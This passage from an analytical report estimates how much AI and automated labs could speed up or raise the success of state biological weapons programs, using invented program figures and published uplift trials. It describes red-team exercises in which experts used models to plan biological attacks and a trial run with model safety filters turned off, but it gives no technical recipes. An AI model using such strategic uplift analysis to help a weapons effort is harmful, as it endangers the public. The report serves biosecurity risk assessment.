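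The most fully documented case is a trial by OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, an American biotechnology company. The companies wanted to find a cheaper mixture for making proteins without growing living cells. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) describes how they connected GPT-5 to Ginkgo's cloud laboratory, an automated laboratory that customers operate remotely through software. GPT-5 designed a batch of mixtures, robots prepared and measured them, and GPT-5 used the results to design the next batch.

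The full paper, *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, by Smith, Wong and colleagues, reports six rounds over six months, with the last three rounds taking only two months. It reports 29,527 different mixtures in those rounds, but gives a higher overall total of 36,000. The cost of the test protein fell 40%, from the previous best of $698 per gram to $422, and the amount of protein per litre rose 27%. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, so by late 2026 it is a sub-frontier model. A program would not need the newest AI to get this kind of help, provided it had a laboratory like Ginkgo's.

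Ginkgo's staff did more of the work than the phrase "autonomous lab" suggests. They wrote all the instructions for the robots, prepared and loaded the materials, and reformulated ingredients that the machines could not dispense accurately. The biggest improvement came in the fourth round. By then the staff had improved two of the main ingredients, and GPT-5 had been given internet access and another group's paper on the same problem, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain came from the model itself.

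The model also once planned an experiment with a negative amount of water, because it included too many ingredients from a longer list it had been given, according to Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology*. But Smith and colleagues found serious design errors in only two of 480 plates, partly because a software check rejected plans that the laboratory could not carry out.

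Supplies limited even two well-connected American companies, whose staff could not buy most of the enzymes GPT-5 suggested. Smith and colleagues also note that materials, not salaries, make up most of the cost of an autonomous laboratory. Automation may therefore let a program need fewer skilled people but make it more dependent on steady deliveries, which export controls interfere with.

Other laboratories report even higher speeds. Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* describes the A-Lab in Berkeley, where robots make and test new materials about 100 times as fast as a human researcher, and a system at the drug company Recursion that can run 2.2 million experiments a week. Chalmers' *Från hypotes och experiment till nya upptäckter* (2026) describes a robot scientist in Sweden that identified open questions about yeast, proposed experiments and evaluated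 the results.

Fast results can still be wrong. A 2023 paper from the A-Lab reported dozens of new materials, but it had to be corrected after outside researchers questioned whether the materials were new. *AI智能体自主完成湿实验室闭环测试* (张, 2026) reports that Google's laboratory agent made a similar mistake on a smaller scale. The agent identified what looked like a better molecule, and only a control experiment showed that the molecule did not recognise its target. The agent then changed its design rules and did better in the next round. Google describes the system as a research prototype, and scientists still review its plans and supervise the robots.

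### Laboratories that adapt themselves

In *AIxBio Horizon Scan*, a review for the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, Teran (2026) reported that experts thought cloud laboratories could automate particular workflows but not the range of tasks a human researcher does. She thought that systems combining design, experiment and retraining might remove the need for laboratory expertise within two to five years.

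Part of that change has come quickly. In November, *Self-Building Labs* (Bai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presented a system that takes a scientific goal and photographs of a laboratory and builds a digital twin, a computer model of the room and its machines. The system uses this model to work out what the robots need to learn. In the main physical test, a person supplied the initial information and approved the plan. The system then prepared 96 small samples with 236 commands, moved them between machines in 19 steps, and monitored them for eight hours. It also learned to load an instrument designed for human hands. This is an advance on the laboratories Teran described, and it is directly relevant to the problem of mismatched equipment. But it was one experiment on one plate of samples, and the system coordinated several robots across connected workstations only in simulation.

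Breakdowns are a harder problem. At the A-Lab, a jammed rack or a spilled sample can stop the work until a graduate student logs in remotely to fix it. *Agentic AI for Self-Driving Laboratories in Soft Matter* (2026), a review of such systems, finds that they fail more often because instruments drift, supplies age or the chosen step turns out to be impossible than because the software chose a slightly worse experiment. *Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* (2026) describes reliable recovery from faults as immature. Because a state can hire technicians to deal with breakdowns, they limit its savings in staff more than its chances of success.

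A government without such a laboratory might rent one remotely. Brockmann and colleagues warn that a weapons program could use a cloud laboratory because it lacks equipment or wants to hide its work, and that customer screening is limited. They think the service would usually help with only certain steps. Few cloud laboratories exist, and most are in countries such as the United States, Britain, China, Canada and Singapore. A foreign company would hold a record of every experiment, which is a serious drawback for a secret program.

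Most states that wanted an automated laboratory could afford to build one. A US national laboratory's new Ginkgo system cost $47 million. A Californian institute studies cattle microbes with a $1 million installation and a staff of two, an engineer and a microbiologist.

### From half a drop to a factory

The main weakness in the case for automation is that its speed comes from making experiments small and running thousands of them side by side. Each mixture in the OpenAI and Ginkgo trial was 20 microlitres, less than half a drop. A production plant has a few large vessels, and the time each batch takes can't be shortened this way.

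The trial shows how badly small-scale results can carry over. The cheapest mixture produced 3.04 grams of protein per litre in small tubes but only 0.29 in the plates that the robots used for most of the work. The volume was the same, and only the shape of the container and the conditions that went with it had changed. If a new container can change the yield tenfold, a result from half a drop of liquid is weak evidence of what a factory would produce. The headline cost comes from the tubes, which staff filled and tested by hand. When the team used one of its best mixtures to make twelve other proteins, a standard test could detect only six of them. OpenAI says it has not yet shown that the results hold at other scales or for other proteins.

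Drug development is a rough guide to what happens when only the early stages get faster. Scientific American reports that the Swiss firm Roche credits AI with developing a cancer drug candidate 25% faster than usual, a useful gain but far short of a hundredfold. According to the Belfer Center, the number of drugs approved per billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, halved roughly every nine years between 1950 and 2012, even though laboratory tools improved enormously. Stricter safety rules probably explain part of that decline, and they would not slow a secret weapons program. Still, the comparison suggests that better tools for finding candidates do not necessarily speed up the later stages.

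AI may eventually change production as well. The Belfer Center notes that CEPI, an international body that funds vaccines, is exploring AI for small automated vaccine plants that could replace some large central ones. If these work, civilian industry will have solved part of the problem of making a biological product reliably in a new place. That would matter much more to a weapons program than another fast laboratory, and small plants would also be harder to notice. The project is still exploratory, so it doesn't show that production has become easy.

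### Whether simulation could replace field tests

Simulation could reduce the number of physical trials instead of speeding them up. Bai and colleagues' system planned the robots' larger movements in the digital twin, and these could often be used directly in the real room. Tasks that needed millimetre precision did not transfer as well because the model of the room contained small errors, so the robots had to learn them by physical trial. These results came from a laboratory, where cameras could keep correcting the model.

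A field test is far less controlled, and none of these civilian projects attempted anything like one, so they give no basis for estimating how many field tests AI could replace. It would likely replace some, since engineers in many industries already use simulation to reject bad designs before building them. But simulations have to be corrected with real measurements, which come from tests. A government with decades of test records could probably use simulation to avoid some new tests, while a government that has never run a test would have nothing to check its model against.

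How much production, testing and delivery hold a program back depends on what the weapon is for. Cross and Carus think that biological weapons are now more likely to be used for assassination and sabotage than for large-area attacks. A program with that aim needs no large plant and perhaps no outdoor tests, so more of its work takes place in a laboratory, where AI and automation have made the most progress. The physical limits therefore protect well against a new program on the Soviet scale, but much less well against a small one run by a security service.

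## How can the value of AI to a whole program be estimated?

An estimate of AI's value to a whole program has to combine the gains on the work that AI improves with all the work it leaves unchanged. If AI halves the time a team needs for its paperwork, the team won't finish its weapon in half the time, because the plant and the test range run no faster. Two simple calculations account for this. Amdahl's law, from computing, gives the time a program saves, and the O-ring model, from economics, gives the rise in its chance of success.

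Both calculations need figures that governments keep secret, so the program figures below are invented. They show how the answers depend on the inputs and are not estimates for Russia, Syria or any other country.

### How much time AI saves

In the 1960s some computer designers expected large gains from having many processors work on one problem in parallel. In *Validity of the single processor approach to achieving large scale computing capabilities* (1967), Amdahl objected that about 40% of the instructions in ordinary computing jobs were housekeeping, which apparently had to run one step after another. Extra processors would not speed that part up. He calculated that even if engineers cut the housekeeping by half or a little more, it would limit the whole machine to between five and seven times its original speed.

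Amdahl made the argument in words. The formula that people now call Amdahl's law is:

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the total time that an improvement affects, s is how many times faster that share becomes, and S is how many times faster the whole job becomes. *Retrospective on Amdahl's Law in the Multicore Era* (Hill and Marty, 2017) gives the example of software that spends 75% of its time in one function. Even if that function became infinitely fast, the software would run at most four times as fast.

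The total time for a weapons program is the length of its critical path, the longest chain of dependent steps. Speeding up work outside this chain doesn't shorten the program. AI might write a training manual in a day instead of a month, but soldiers won't start training any earlier if they have to wait two years for a weapon. So p is the share of the critical path spent on desk work, such as reading, planning, calculating and making sense of old records, and s is how much AI speeds that work up.

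A hypothetical dormant program would need ten years to produce a usable weapon without AI. Desk work takes 4.5 of those years, because the staff must work out what their predecessors knew, and physical work takes the other 5.5. If AI makes the desk work three times as fast, it takes 1.5 years. The physical work still takes 5.5, so the program finishes in seven years instead of ten. The table compares it with two other ten-year programs.

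| Invented program | Desk share (p) | Desk speed-up (s) | Overall speed-up (S) | Years saved | Highest possible S | Most years AI could save |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established | 0.20 | 3 | 1.15 | 1.3 | 1.25 | 2 |
| Dormant | 0.45 | 3 | 1.43 | 3 | 1.82 | 4.5 |
| New | 0.30 | 1.5 | 1.11 | 1 | 1.43 | 3 |

The established program has little desk work left on its critical path because its staff already know most of the answers. The new program has more, but its staff use AI poorly, so it saves the least time of the three.

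The last two columns give the ceilings. As s grows without limit, p/s approaches zero and S approaches 1/(1 − p). An AI that did all the desk work instantly would still leave the established program with eight years of physical work. *Between Spark and Silicon* (Wang, 2026) uses the same 20% share in an example about computer chips and reaches the same ceiling of 1.25. One supplier of chip-design software reports speed-ups of up to 50 times on a selected design task, but Wang warns that such figures do not measure how much sooner anyone gets a finished chip.

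Under this formula, returns also diminish quickly. The years saved equal the program's length times p times (1 − 1/s), so an AI that triples the speed of desk work saves two thirds as much time as one that makes it instant. Doubling s from 3 to 6 would save the established program four more months and the dormant one nine. The new program would save an extra year if its staff learned to use their current AI as well as the other programs' staff use theirs.

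These savings compare AI with no help. The marginal value of AI is smaller if the program can get help elsewhere. Suppose the dormant program could rehire retired specialists who would double the speed of its desk work. They would save 2.25 years, so using AI instead would save only nine months more. If the specialists have died or emigrated, AI would save the full three years.

Software development shows how a large gain at one stage can shrink before it reaches the finished product. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers as they adopted successive AI tools. Together, the tools raised the number of code changes developers recorded by 180%, but the number of projects they worked on by only 50% and the number of releases by 30%. The study attributes the difference to later stages, such as review, that still depend on people.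 Under Amdahl's law, a 2.8-fold gain in coding would produce a 1.3-fold gain in releases if coding took up about 36% of the time needed to produce a release. This is a loose application of the law, since the study measured output rather than time, and the paper cautions that its numbers may not carry over to other fields. A weapons program would probably lose more of the gain, because it also depends on factories and test ranges, which software releases don't need.

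### Why the same AI helps some organisations more

The new program in the table gets only half the desk speed-up of the other two. The usual explanation for such a gap is absorptive capacity, the ability to use outside knowledge. Cohen and Levinthal (1990), in *Absorptive Capacity*, developed the idea for companies and argued that this ability depends largely on what a company already knows. They cite an experiment in which students who already knew the programming language Pascal learned another, LISP, much more effectively than those who didn't, partly because they understood the underlying concepts better. Similarly, an engineer who has run a plant will get more out of an AI's explanation of a failed batch than a colleague who has only read about running one.

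An organisation's absorptive capacity depends on how well its members share information, as well as on each member's own capacity. Somebody has to notice a useful piece of information, know which colleague needs it, and explain it in terms that the colleague understands. Giving AI to its best scientist therefore won't by itself overcome a new program's low absorptive capacity. Secret compartments lower an established program's absorptive capacity because they restrict this sharing.

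Cohen and Levinthal also argue that a company that neglects a field early on may find it very hard to enter later, because learning builds on earlier learning. This favours a dormant program that has kept some of its people over a new one with the same budget. They add that a close-knit group can become so attached to its own methods and vocabulary that it ignores ideas from outside. An established program with excellent scientists might therefore get less from AI than their expertise suggests.

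Cohen and Levinthal were writing about companies, long before a source of outside knowledge could answer follow-up questions. AI can explain the same point several times, at whatever level the reader needs, which is part of what an expert go-between does. Sundaram's *Understanding AI-enabled biological threats* reports that RAND research suggests AI could erode the barrier of absorptive capacity, especially as biotechnology becomes more automated. This seems right for individuals but is less convincing for organisations, where staff still have to ask the right question, believe the answer and put it into practice at the plant. Even if AI closed the gap completely and raised the new program's s to 3, the program would save two years, one fewer than the dormant program, because less of its critical path is desk work.

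The Cambridge passage on AI's usefulness that Cross and Carus quote and cite as Norwood (2025) also comes from Sundaram's article. Amdahl's law can account for some of the factors listed there. The stages at which AI helps determine p, and absorptive capacity affects s. Existing capabilities also affect whether a program succeeds, which saving years of work does not guarantee.

### How much AI raises the chance of success

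In 1986 the space shuttle Challenger exploded because one kind of component among thousands, the rubber seals called O-rings, malfunctioned in the cold. Kremer (1993) named an economic model after them in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, partly to explain why small differences in workers' skill could produce very large differences in wealth between countries. In the model, the value of a product depends on the quality of each task needed to make it, multiplied together, so one badly done task spoils the good work on all the others. The model also assumes that quantity can't make up for quality, so two mediocre chefs, for example, can't replace a good one.

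To apply this to weapons, suppose that a program must get through research, production, testing and delivery. Its chance of producing a working weapon is the product of its chances of getting through each stage. A program with a 90% chance at every stage succeeds about 66% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.656). The next table assumes that AI improves only one stage.

| Invented program | Chances at the four stages | Stage that AI improves | Overall chance without AI | Overall chance with AI | Absolute gain | Relative gain |
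|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.9 to 0.95 | 0.656 | 0.693 | 0.036 | 1.06 times |
| Dormant | 0.4, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.205 | 0.307 | 0.102 | 1.5 times |
| New | 0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.3 to 0.6 | 0.008 | 0.016 | 0.008 | 2 times |

The new program gains the most as a ratio but the least in absolute terms. AI doubles its chance of success, but it would still fail more than 98 times out of 100. For a government worried about one particular program, the absolute gain is the better measure, and by that measure the dormant program gains about thirteen times as much as the new one. Ratios matter more if there are many new programs, because their small gains add up. But it would take about thirteen new programs to match the dormant program's gain, and Cross and Carus count no more than ten biological programs of any kind active at one time.

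The absolute gain equals the improvement at one stage multiplied by the chances of success at the other three. A better researcher or AI is therefore worth most to an organisation that does everything else well. Kremer uses the same logic to explain why highly skilled people tend to work together. The established program does everything else well but has little room to improve. The new program has plenty of room, but its other stages are so weak that even an AI that made one stage certain to succeed would raise its overall chance of success to at most 2.7%. The dormant program gains so much because AI can address its one serious weakness and the rest of the program works.

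The third condition may easily fail. Suppose air strikes or inspectors have removed most of the dormant program's facilities and equipment, so its chance of success at the production stage falls from 0.8 to 0.2. AI now raises its overall chance from 0.051 to 0.077. This gain of 0.026 is smaller than the established program's 0.036, although the dormant program has the same AI, staff and archive as before. The dormant program gains less than the established one when its chance at the production stage is below about 0.28.

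AI multiplies the dormant program's chance by 1.5 throughout this change, so an analyst who reported only the ratio would miss the change. In the calculation of time, reporting only the years saved can mislead. If the lost plant adds five years of rebuilding to the critical path, AI still saves three years, but out of fifteen instead of ten. If the staff can do their desk work during construction, AI may save no time at all, because 4.5 years of reading fit inside five years of construction.

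Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that damage to a single link in a chain can cause large losses. He is worried about people who use AI to attack banks or laboratories, but the same reasoning applies to weapons programs. A government that can't keep AI away from a hostile program can still reduce AI's value to that program by making production harder.

AI might improve more than one stage. If it doubled the new program's chance of success at all four stages, the overall chance would rise sixteenfold, from 0.008 to 0.130, and the absolute gain would exceed the dormant program's. But AI would have to help as much with production, testing and delivery as with research, and the civilian evidence gives little reason to expect this soon. Doubling the chance at only two stages would add 0.024 to the overall chance.

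### What happens when the stages affect one another

Multiplying the chances of success at each stage is correct only if the stages succeed or fail independently, as Kremer assumes. Real programs break this assumption because some causes of failure affect the whole organisation. A leader who appoints loyal but incompetent managers will probably do so in the laboratory, the plant and the test unit.

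At the opposite extreme from independence, one hidden factor, such as the quality of management, would decide the outcome at every stage. Any program good enough to pass its hardest stage would then pass the rest, so its overall chance would equal its chance at that stage. On the figures in the table, AI would raise the dormant program's chance from 0.4 to 0.6. The new program would stay at 0.3, because the three stages that AI had not improved would be as hard as before, and the established program would stay at 0.9 for the same reason. Real programs presumably fall somewhere between these extremes. The dormant program gains most at both extremes, but the new program's chance doubles only if the stages are independent.

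Using AI at one stage can also improve work at other stages, which increases its value. Gans describes a "focus mechanism" in *The Last Ten Per Cent*, in which people relieved of one task do their remaining tasks better because they have more time for them. For example, a radiologist who no longer sorts routine scans can think harder about difficult diagnoses. If AI frees the dormant program's scientists to spend more time in the plant, and this raises the chance of success there from 0.8 to 0.85, the program's total gain grows from 0.102 to 0.122. Automating one task therefore changes the return to automating others, as Gans and Goldfarb point out in *O-Ring Automation*. The effect is likely to be strongest in small programs, where the same few people do several jobs.

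### Repeated attempts and a different order of work

Amdahl's law treats the amount of physical work as fixed, but programs repeat failed trials, and good advice can prevent some of the repeats. Suppose that a quarter of the established program's eight physical years is spent on repeats that better planning would avoid. AI would then save those two years in addition to the 1.3 years at the desk, and the overall speed-up would be 1.5. This exceeds the ceiling of 1.25, which applies only if AI leaves the physical work unchanged. Treating physical work as fixed is probably the most serious flaw in the time calculation, and it makes AI look less useful than it is.

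Estimates can also overstate AI's value. Wang warns that AI can generate more chip designs than engineers and their tools can check, so that fewer designs are accepted even though more are proposed. A program with one test site could have the same problem if its scientists, using AI, sent the site ten ideas instead of two.

Repeated attempts matter even more for the chance of success. The O-ring calculation assumes one try at each stage, but a patient government can pay for several. With three independent tries, a stage with a 30% chance succeeds about 66% of the time, and the new program's overall chance without AI rises from 0.008 to about 0.19. The two calculations are connected because extra tries take time. If AI shortens each try, a program can fit more of them into the same ten years. Tries are rarely independent, though. A team that misunderstands why its first attempt failed is likely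 to fail in the same way again, and AI may be most useful when it corrects the misunderstanding.

A program might even choose not to finish early. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), which applies Amdahl's formula to AI-assisted work, mentions Gustafson's law, a well-known reply to Amdahl from computing. By this reasoning, people with more capacity can take on more work in the same time instead of finishing the same work sooner. A weapons program that did this would still take ten years, so its length would not show that AI had made a difference. But it would have compared more options on paper before building anything, which would raise its chance of success.

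AI may also change who does what, and in what order. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models work as a sequence of steps in which a person checks AI's output before passing it on. AI can do several suitable steps in a row with only the final result checked, but if other work separates those steps, each needs its own check. Ten desk tasks in a row might therefore need one check, while the same ten tasks scattered between laboratory trials would need ten. AI would save much more time in the first case, even though the share of desk work is the same. The gains can also come in jumps, because a slightly better AI may change nothing until it is reliable enough to run a longer chain of steps by itself. Demirer and colleagues find in business records that, as their model predicts, AI does less of the work where the steps that suit it are scattered.

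This probably favours dormant programs, at least at the beginning, when a great deal of reading and reconstruction comes before any physical work. An established program's desk work is more likely to be scattered between trials, but it has experienced people to redeploy. In a version of Kremer's model with sequential tasks, the best workers do the last ones, because a late mistake wastes all the earlier work. An established program could similarly let AI handle routine analysis and move its veterans to testing.

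### How far to trust the numbers

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, tried to put real estimates into a calculation of this kind for attacks by individuals. He notes that state programs need a separate analysis. He divided the path to an attack into stages, gave each a number based on past cases and expert opinion, and asked six specialists and five superforecasters (people with unusually good records of prediction) to review the result. Their typical answers were close to his. But his range for the yearly probability of an epidemic from such an attack, if AI became much more helpful, ran from 0.15% to 13%, a more than eightyfold difference, even though he could draw on published cases and surveys.

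For a state program the range would likely be wider still, because Cross and Carus note that most governments restrict information even about programs they have closed. A precise figure for what AI adds to a country's program would therefore be of little use. It makes more sense to vary the inputs and look for conclusions that hold over most of the plausible range. Hill and Marty recommend simple formulas for much the same reason. They found that such formulas encourage readers to question the assumptions, whereas people too often trust a detailed simulation. They also admit that their own formulas led them to some wrong predictions about computer chips.

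Some inputs also deserve more effort than others. Misjudging the quality of the established program's research team barely changes the result, because AI adds little there either way. The dormant program's production plant matters more, since an error about it can reverse the ranking, but outsiders can observe a plant more easily than a team or an archive.

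## Do experts or beginners gain more from AI?

The calculations above assumed that experienced staff gain more from AI than inexperienced staff do. Researchers have started to test such assumptions by giving some people AI and others only the internet, then comparing their work. So far, beginners have made the largest proportional gains, because they start close to zero, while trained people have produced the best work. Nobody seems to have published a controlled trial of experts using AI in a laboratory, although such a trial would be the most informative about state programs.

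### Beginners at a computer

The most quoted result is that AI makes beginners about four times as accurate. It comes from *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), which tested people with little biology experience on eight groups of hard problems to solve at a computer. Ten participants from subjects such as English and philosophy answered written questions, sometimes with AI and sometimes without it. Another 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, typically did one long task each, either with AI or without it. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. The models were the leading ones of mid-2025, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

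The exact figure is an odds ratio of 4.16 (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), meaning that the ratio of right to wrong answers was about four times as high with AI. The share of right answers rose from about 5% to just over 17%, roughly a 3.5-fold increase, but the beginners still got more than four in five answers wrong with AI.

Beginners using AI beat experts on three of the four tests for which Zhang and colleagues had expert scores. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the beginners had ample time. The experts also worked without AI, so this comparison can't show which group gains more from it. The study does show that beginners didn't make full use of the AI. On a molecular biology test, AI models working alone scored 0.49, while beginners using AI scored 0.25 and experts 0.33.

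AI made no clear difference on one long virology task, where the group without it scored 0.58 and the group with it 0.53. All the participants had the key published paper, so they had to understand it but not find it. The task had problems, including an accidental omission from the instructions and some refusals by the models. Even so, the result is some evidence against the idea that AI is especially useful to a program that already holds the right documents.

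### Beginners in a laboratory

The largest laboratory trial found much less. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Over eight weeks, the participants taught themselves five standard techniques that together model the work of building a virus, using a harmless one. All of them could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the leading AI models, with the filters that block dangerous questions turned off.

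The main measure was how many people completed the three core techniques. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) did so, a difference far too small to be meaningful.

The often-cited figure of 1.42 from this trial is a different measure. So few participants finished that Hong and colleagues afterwards pooled the results from all five techniques in a statistical model. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with anything from a moderate loss to more than a doubling. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core techniques. The trial is weak evidence that AI does nothing for beginners, but fairly good evidence against a very large effect. Specialists and experienced forecasters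 had expected 27% of the AI group to finish, compared with 12% of the others.

AI helped most clearly with growing cells. In the AI group, 69% succeeded, compared with 55% of the group without AI, and they did so about six days sooner. The AI group also got further on 21 of the 22 smaller steps the team tracked. They did worse than hoped at a task that required choosing the right materials, because the models often recommended the wrong ones. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which fits the argument that people learn some skills best by watching someone else. Over the eight weeks, the AI group lost some faith in AI, while the other group became more convinced that it would have helped them.

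*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports a smaller trial that looks more favourable to AI. Ten employees of Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, attempted a common three-day procedure with bacteria. None had laboratory experience. Three of the five who had OpenAI's o1 succeeded at the first attempt, against one of the five who had only the internet. After a second attempt, four people in the o1 group and three in the internet group had succeeded. Scientists helped participants who got stuck. The groups were also so small that one person's luck could change a group's success rate by 20 percentage points.

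The trials look more consistent when their results are set out as percentages.

| Trial and task | Success without AI | Success with AI | Ratio | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, computer tasks | about 5% | about 17% | about 3.4 | about 12 |
| Hong and colleagues, three core techniques | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 | −1.4 |
| Hong and colleagues, growing cells | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.2 | 13.5 |
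| Romero-Severson and colleagues, first attempt | 20% | 60% | 3.0 | 40 |
| Romero-Severson and colleagues, two attempts | 60% | 80% | 1.3 | 20 |

AI raised success at growing cells and accuracy on the computer tasks by about the same number of percentage points. The ratio is nearly three times as large for the computer tasks only because hardly anyone got them right without AI.

### Trained biologists and weapons specialists

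The main evidence on trained people comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Before the limited release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, Anthropic gave biologists with doctorates, none of whom had worked on weapons or defence, 16 hours to write a complete plan for a difficult but published virology procedure. Six had only the internet, ten had the older Claude Opus 4.6 and twelve had Mythos Preview. Graders checked each plan for 18 critical failures, any of which would have ruined the procedure.

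The plans made with Mythos Preview had an average of 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for Opus 4.6, and were significantly better than the internet group's plans. According to secondary accounts, average scores were 64% of the maximum with Mythos Preview and 37% with the internet alone. That would be a ratio of about 1.7, well below the ratio for beginners on computer tasks, but from a much higher starting score. No plan was complete, and the best had two critical failures. The trial assessed only written plans, and nobody carried them out.

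Mythos Preview also wrote five plans alone, which averaged 4.0 critical failures. The biologists therefore seem to have added little to what the model could do by itself, much like the beginners in the study by Zhang and colleagues. A doctorate in a neighbouring field may not be enough to catch the model's mistakes.

When Anthropic asked ten biologists to use the model to plan a catastrophic attack, graders found serious technical gaps even in the best plans. Specialists in biological defence and related fields did better with the model and could consistently produce largely feasible plans. Anthropic concludes that the model multiplies the abilities people already have. The comparison shows that specialists get further with AI, but it doesn't show that they gain more from it, because no specialists worked without the model. Anthropic assumes that experts could produce credible plans without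 it. The typical specialist rated the model's help 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, meaning it saved an expert meaningful time.

The evidence on chemistry is thinner. Anthropic tested a later model, Claude Mythos 5, by comparing seven chemists with doctorates who had access to it against three who had only the internet. It reports a significant benefit, which the participants mostly described as moderate. Specialists in chemical weapons rated the model's help higher than their colleagues in biology typically did, but they also found that it made errors in basic arithmetic and gave production plans that only trained chemists could carry out.

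In January 2024, OpenAI ran one of the few trials to include both experienced and inexperienced people. It gave planning tasks to 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students, and let some in each group use GPT-4. On a ten-point accuracy scale, experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher than those without it, and students scored 0.25 points higher. The results suggest a larger absolute gain for experts, but neither gain was statistically significant and GPT-4 is now very old.

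### Why experts can get further while beginners gain more as a ratio

The specialists who tested Claude disagreed about whom it helps most. Several testers of Mythos Preview independently concluded that it helps most in the fields a user knows least about. One of them warned that this might be an illusion, because people have trouble spotting errors outside their own field. Anthropic found that, in chemistry, Mythos 5 gave more help to users with more expertise and more skill at using AI.

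Both observations can be true. Beginners have more to learn from AI because it supplies knowledge that they lack and experts mostly have, but experts are better at catching its mistakes. In tests of a later model, Mythos 5.1, Anthropic saw that users who knew how to challenge the model's advice caught more of its errors, while others carried them forward.

An invented example shows how these effects combine. Suppose a plan has ten steps, and one wrong step ruins it. Without AI, a beginner gets each step right 60% of the time and an expert 90%. The AI is also right 90% of the time. The beginner accepts everything it suggests, while the expert catches most of its errors and, with its help, gets each step right 98% of the time.

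| Invented plan | Beginner without AI | Beginner with AI | Expert without AI | Expert with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 0.6% | 35% | 35% | 82% |
| 30 steps | almost 0% | 4% | 4% | 55% |

For the ten-step plan, AI makes the beginner nearly 60 times as likely to succeed and the expert only 2.3 times as likely. But the expert's chance of success rises by 47 percentage points, compared with 34 for the beginner. With thirty steps, the expert gains 50 points and the beginner only 4. The beginner's ratio becomes enormous but means very little, as with the invented new program above.

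The result depends on how reliable the AI is. If it were right on 99.9% of steps, the beginner would complete the thirty-step plan 97% of the time, and the expert's judgment would hardly matter. The advantage that experts have today may shrink as models improve, at least for work on paper. It should last longer in a laboratory, where following correct advice also takes skill.

### Whether AI can replace a specialist

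Governments seldom have to rely on complete beginners, but they may lack specialists a program needs. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, suggests that experts in neighbouring fields may use AI to fill such gaps.

Anthropic tested this with Mythos 5 in an exercise with a peaceful purpose. Six biologists, each paired with an expert in using AI, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop against an imaginary engineered disease. Three were specialists in plant disease, including two world leaders on the disease in question, and three were general microbiologists. Two of the three generalist teams produced better plans than any specialist team.

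Anthropic only partly reproduced this result when it repeated the exercise with Mythos 5.1, using three generalist and two specialist teams. The specialists did slightly better, partly because they noticed technical problems that the model had missed. But the graders could not reliably tell which plans came from specialists, and the best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure.

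Every team in both exercises used AI, so neither exercise measured uplift directly. But the specialists would presumably have done much better than the generalists without AI, and if so, the generalists gained more from it. Eleven teams is a small sample, but it is reasonable evidence that AI can largely close the gap in planning between a trained biologist and a specialist. For state programs, this result is more worrying than anything in the trials of beginners, because a government with competent scientists but no specialists is in the generalists' position.

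The exercise also gives a rough idea of how much AI speeds up desk work. The graders estimated that the plans made with Mythos 5 would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI, and the teams wrote them in two days. That is about 36 times faster, compared with three times faster in the invented programs above. The estimate is a judgment about a single task, so it would be unwise to apply it to all of a program's desk work. Even if all desk work sped up that much, the invented established program would save only 1.9 years instead of 1.3.

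### What changes when a whole program uses AI

Some of the differences between a program's staff and the people in these trials make AI less valuable to the staff. The comparison groups had only the internet, but scientists in an established program can ask colleagues and read their own records, so AI adds less for them than it did in the trials. Hong and colleagues also supplied an equipped laboratory and its materials, and their participants never had to combine the separate techniques into one process or hand work to another team, which were the tasks that caused so much trouble at Stepnogorsk.

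The closest thing to a trial of a staffed team was an exercise in which five groups of three used Mythos 5 to plan a biological attack. Each group had a biologist, a person with operational experience and a skilled AI user. Anthropic reports that participants felt the model helped least with acquisition and production, and that every plan had critical gaps. Three people planning for a short time don't face all the problems that dozens would face over years, but the result fits the evidence that production is hard to speed up.

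Averages can also mislead, because a program needs only one good plan. In the virology trial, plans made with Mythos Preview had on average about a third fewer critical failures than those made with Opus 4.6, but the best plan in each group had two. A government that collected several plans and chose the best might have gained nothing from the newer model. But a team could compare its members' plans and correct some of the errors, which the trial's participants could not do.

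Comparing plans would catch fewer mistakes if everybody used the same model. Testers of Mythos 5.1 found that it tended to arrive at the same design however they phrased their requests. Scientists who rely on one model may therefore be more likely to all make the same mistake than scientists who work separately. AI could then improve each person's work while making the group less likely to discover that its whole approach is wrong.

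Other differences suggest that the trials understate what AI could do for a state. Hong and colleagues gave their participants four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of those with AI never showed it a picture of their work. A government could train its staff for months and build software around the model. In an account published by the AI evaluation group METR (2026), a member of the trial's team warns that such trials may underestimate what AI can do in the real world because many people are slow to learn how to use it.

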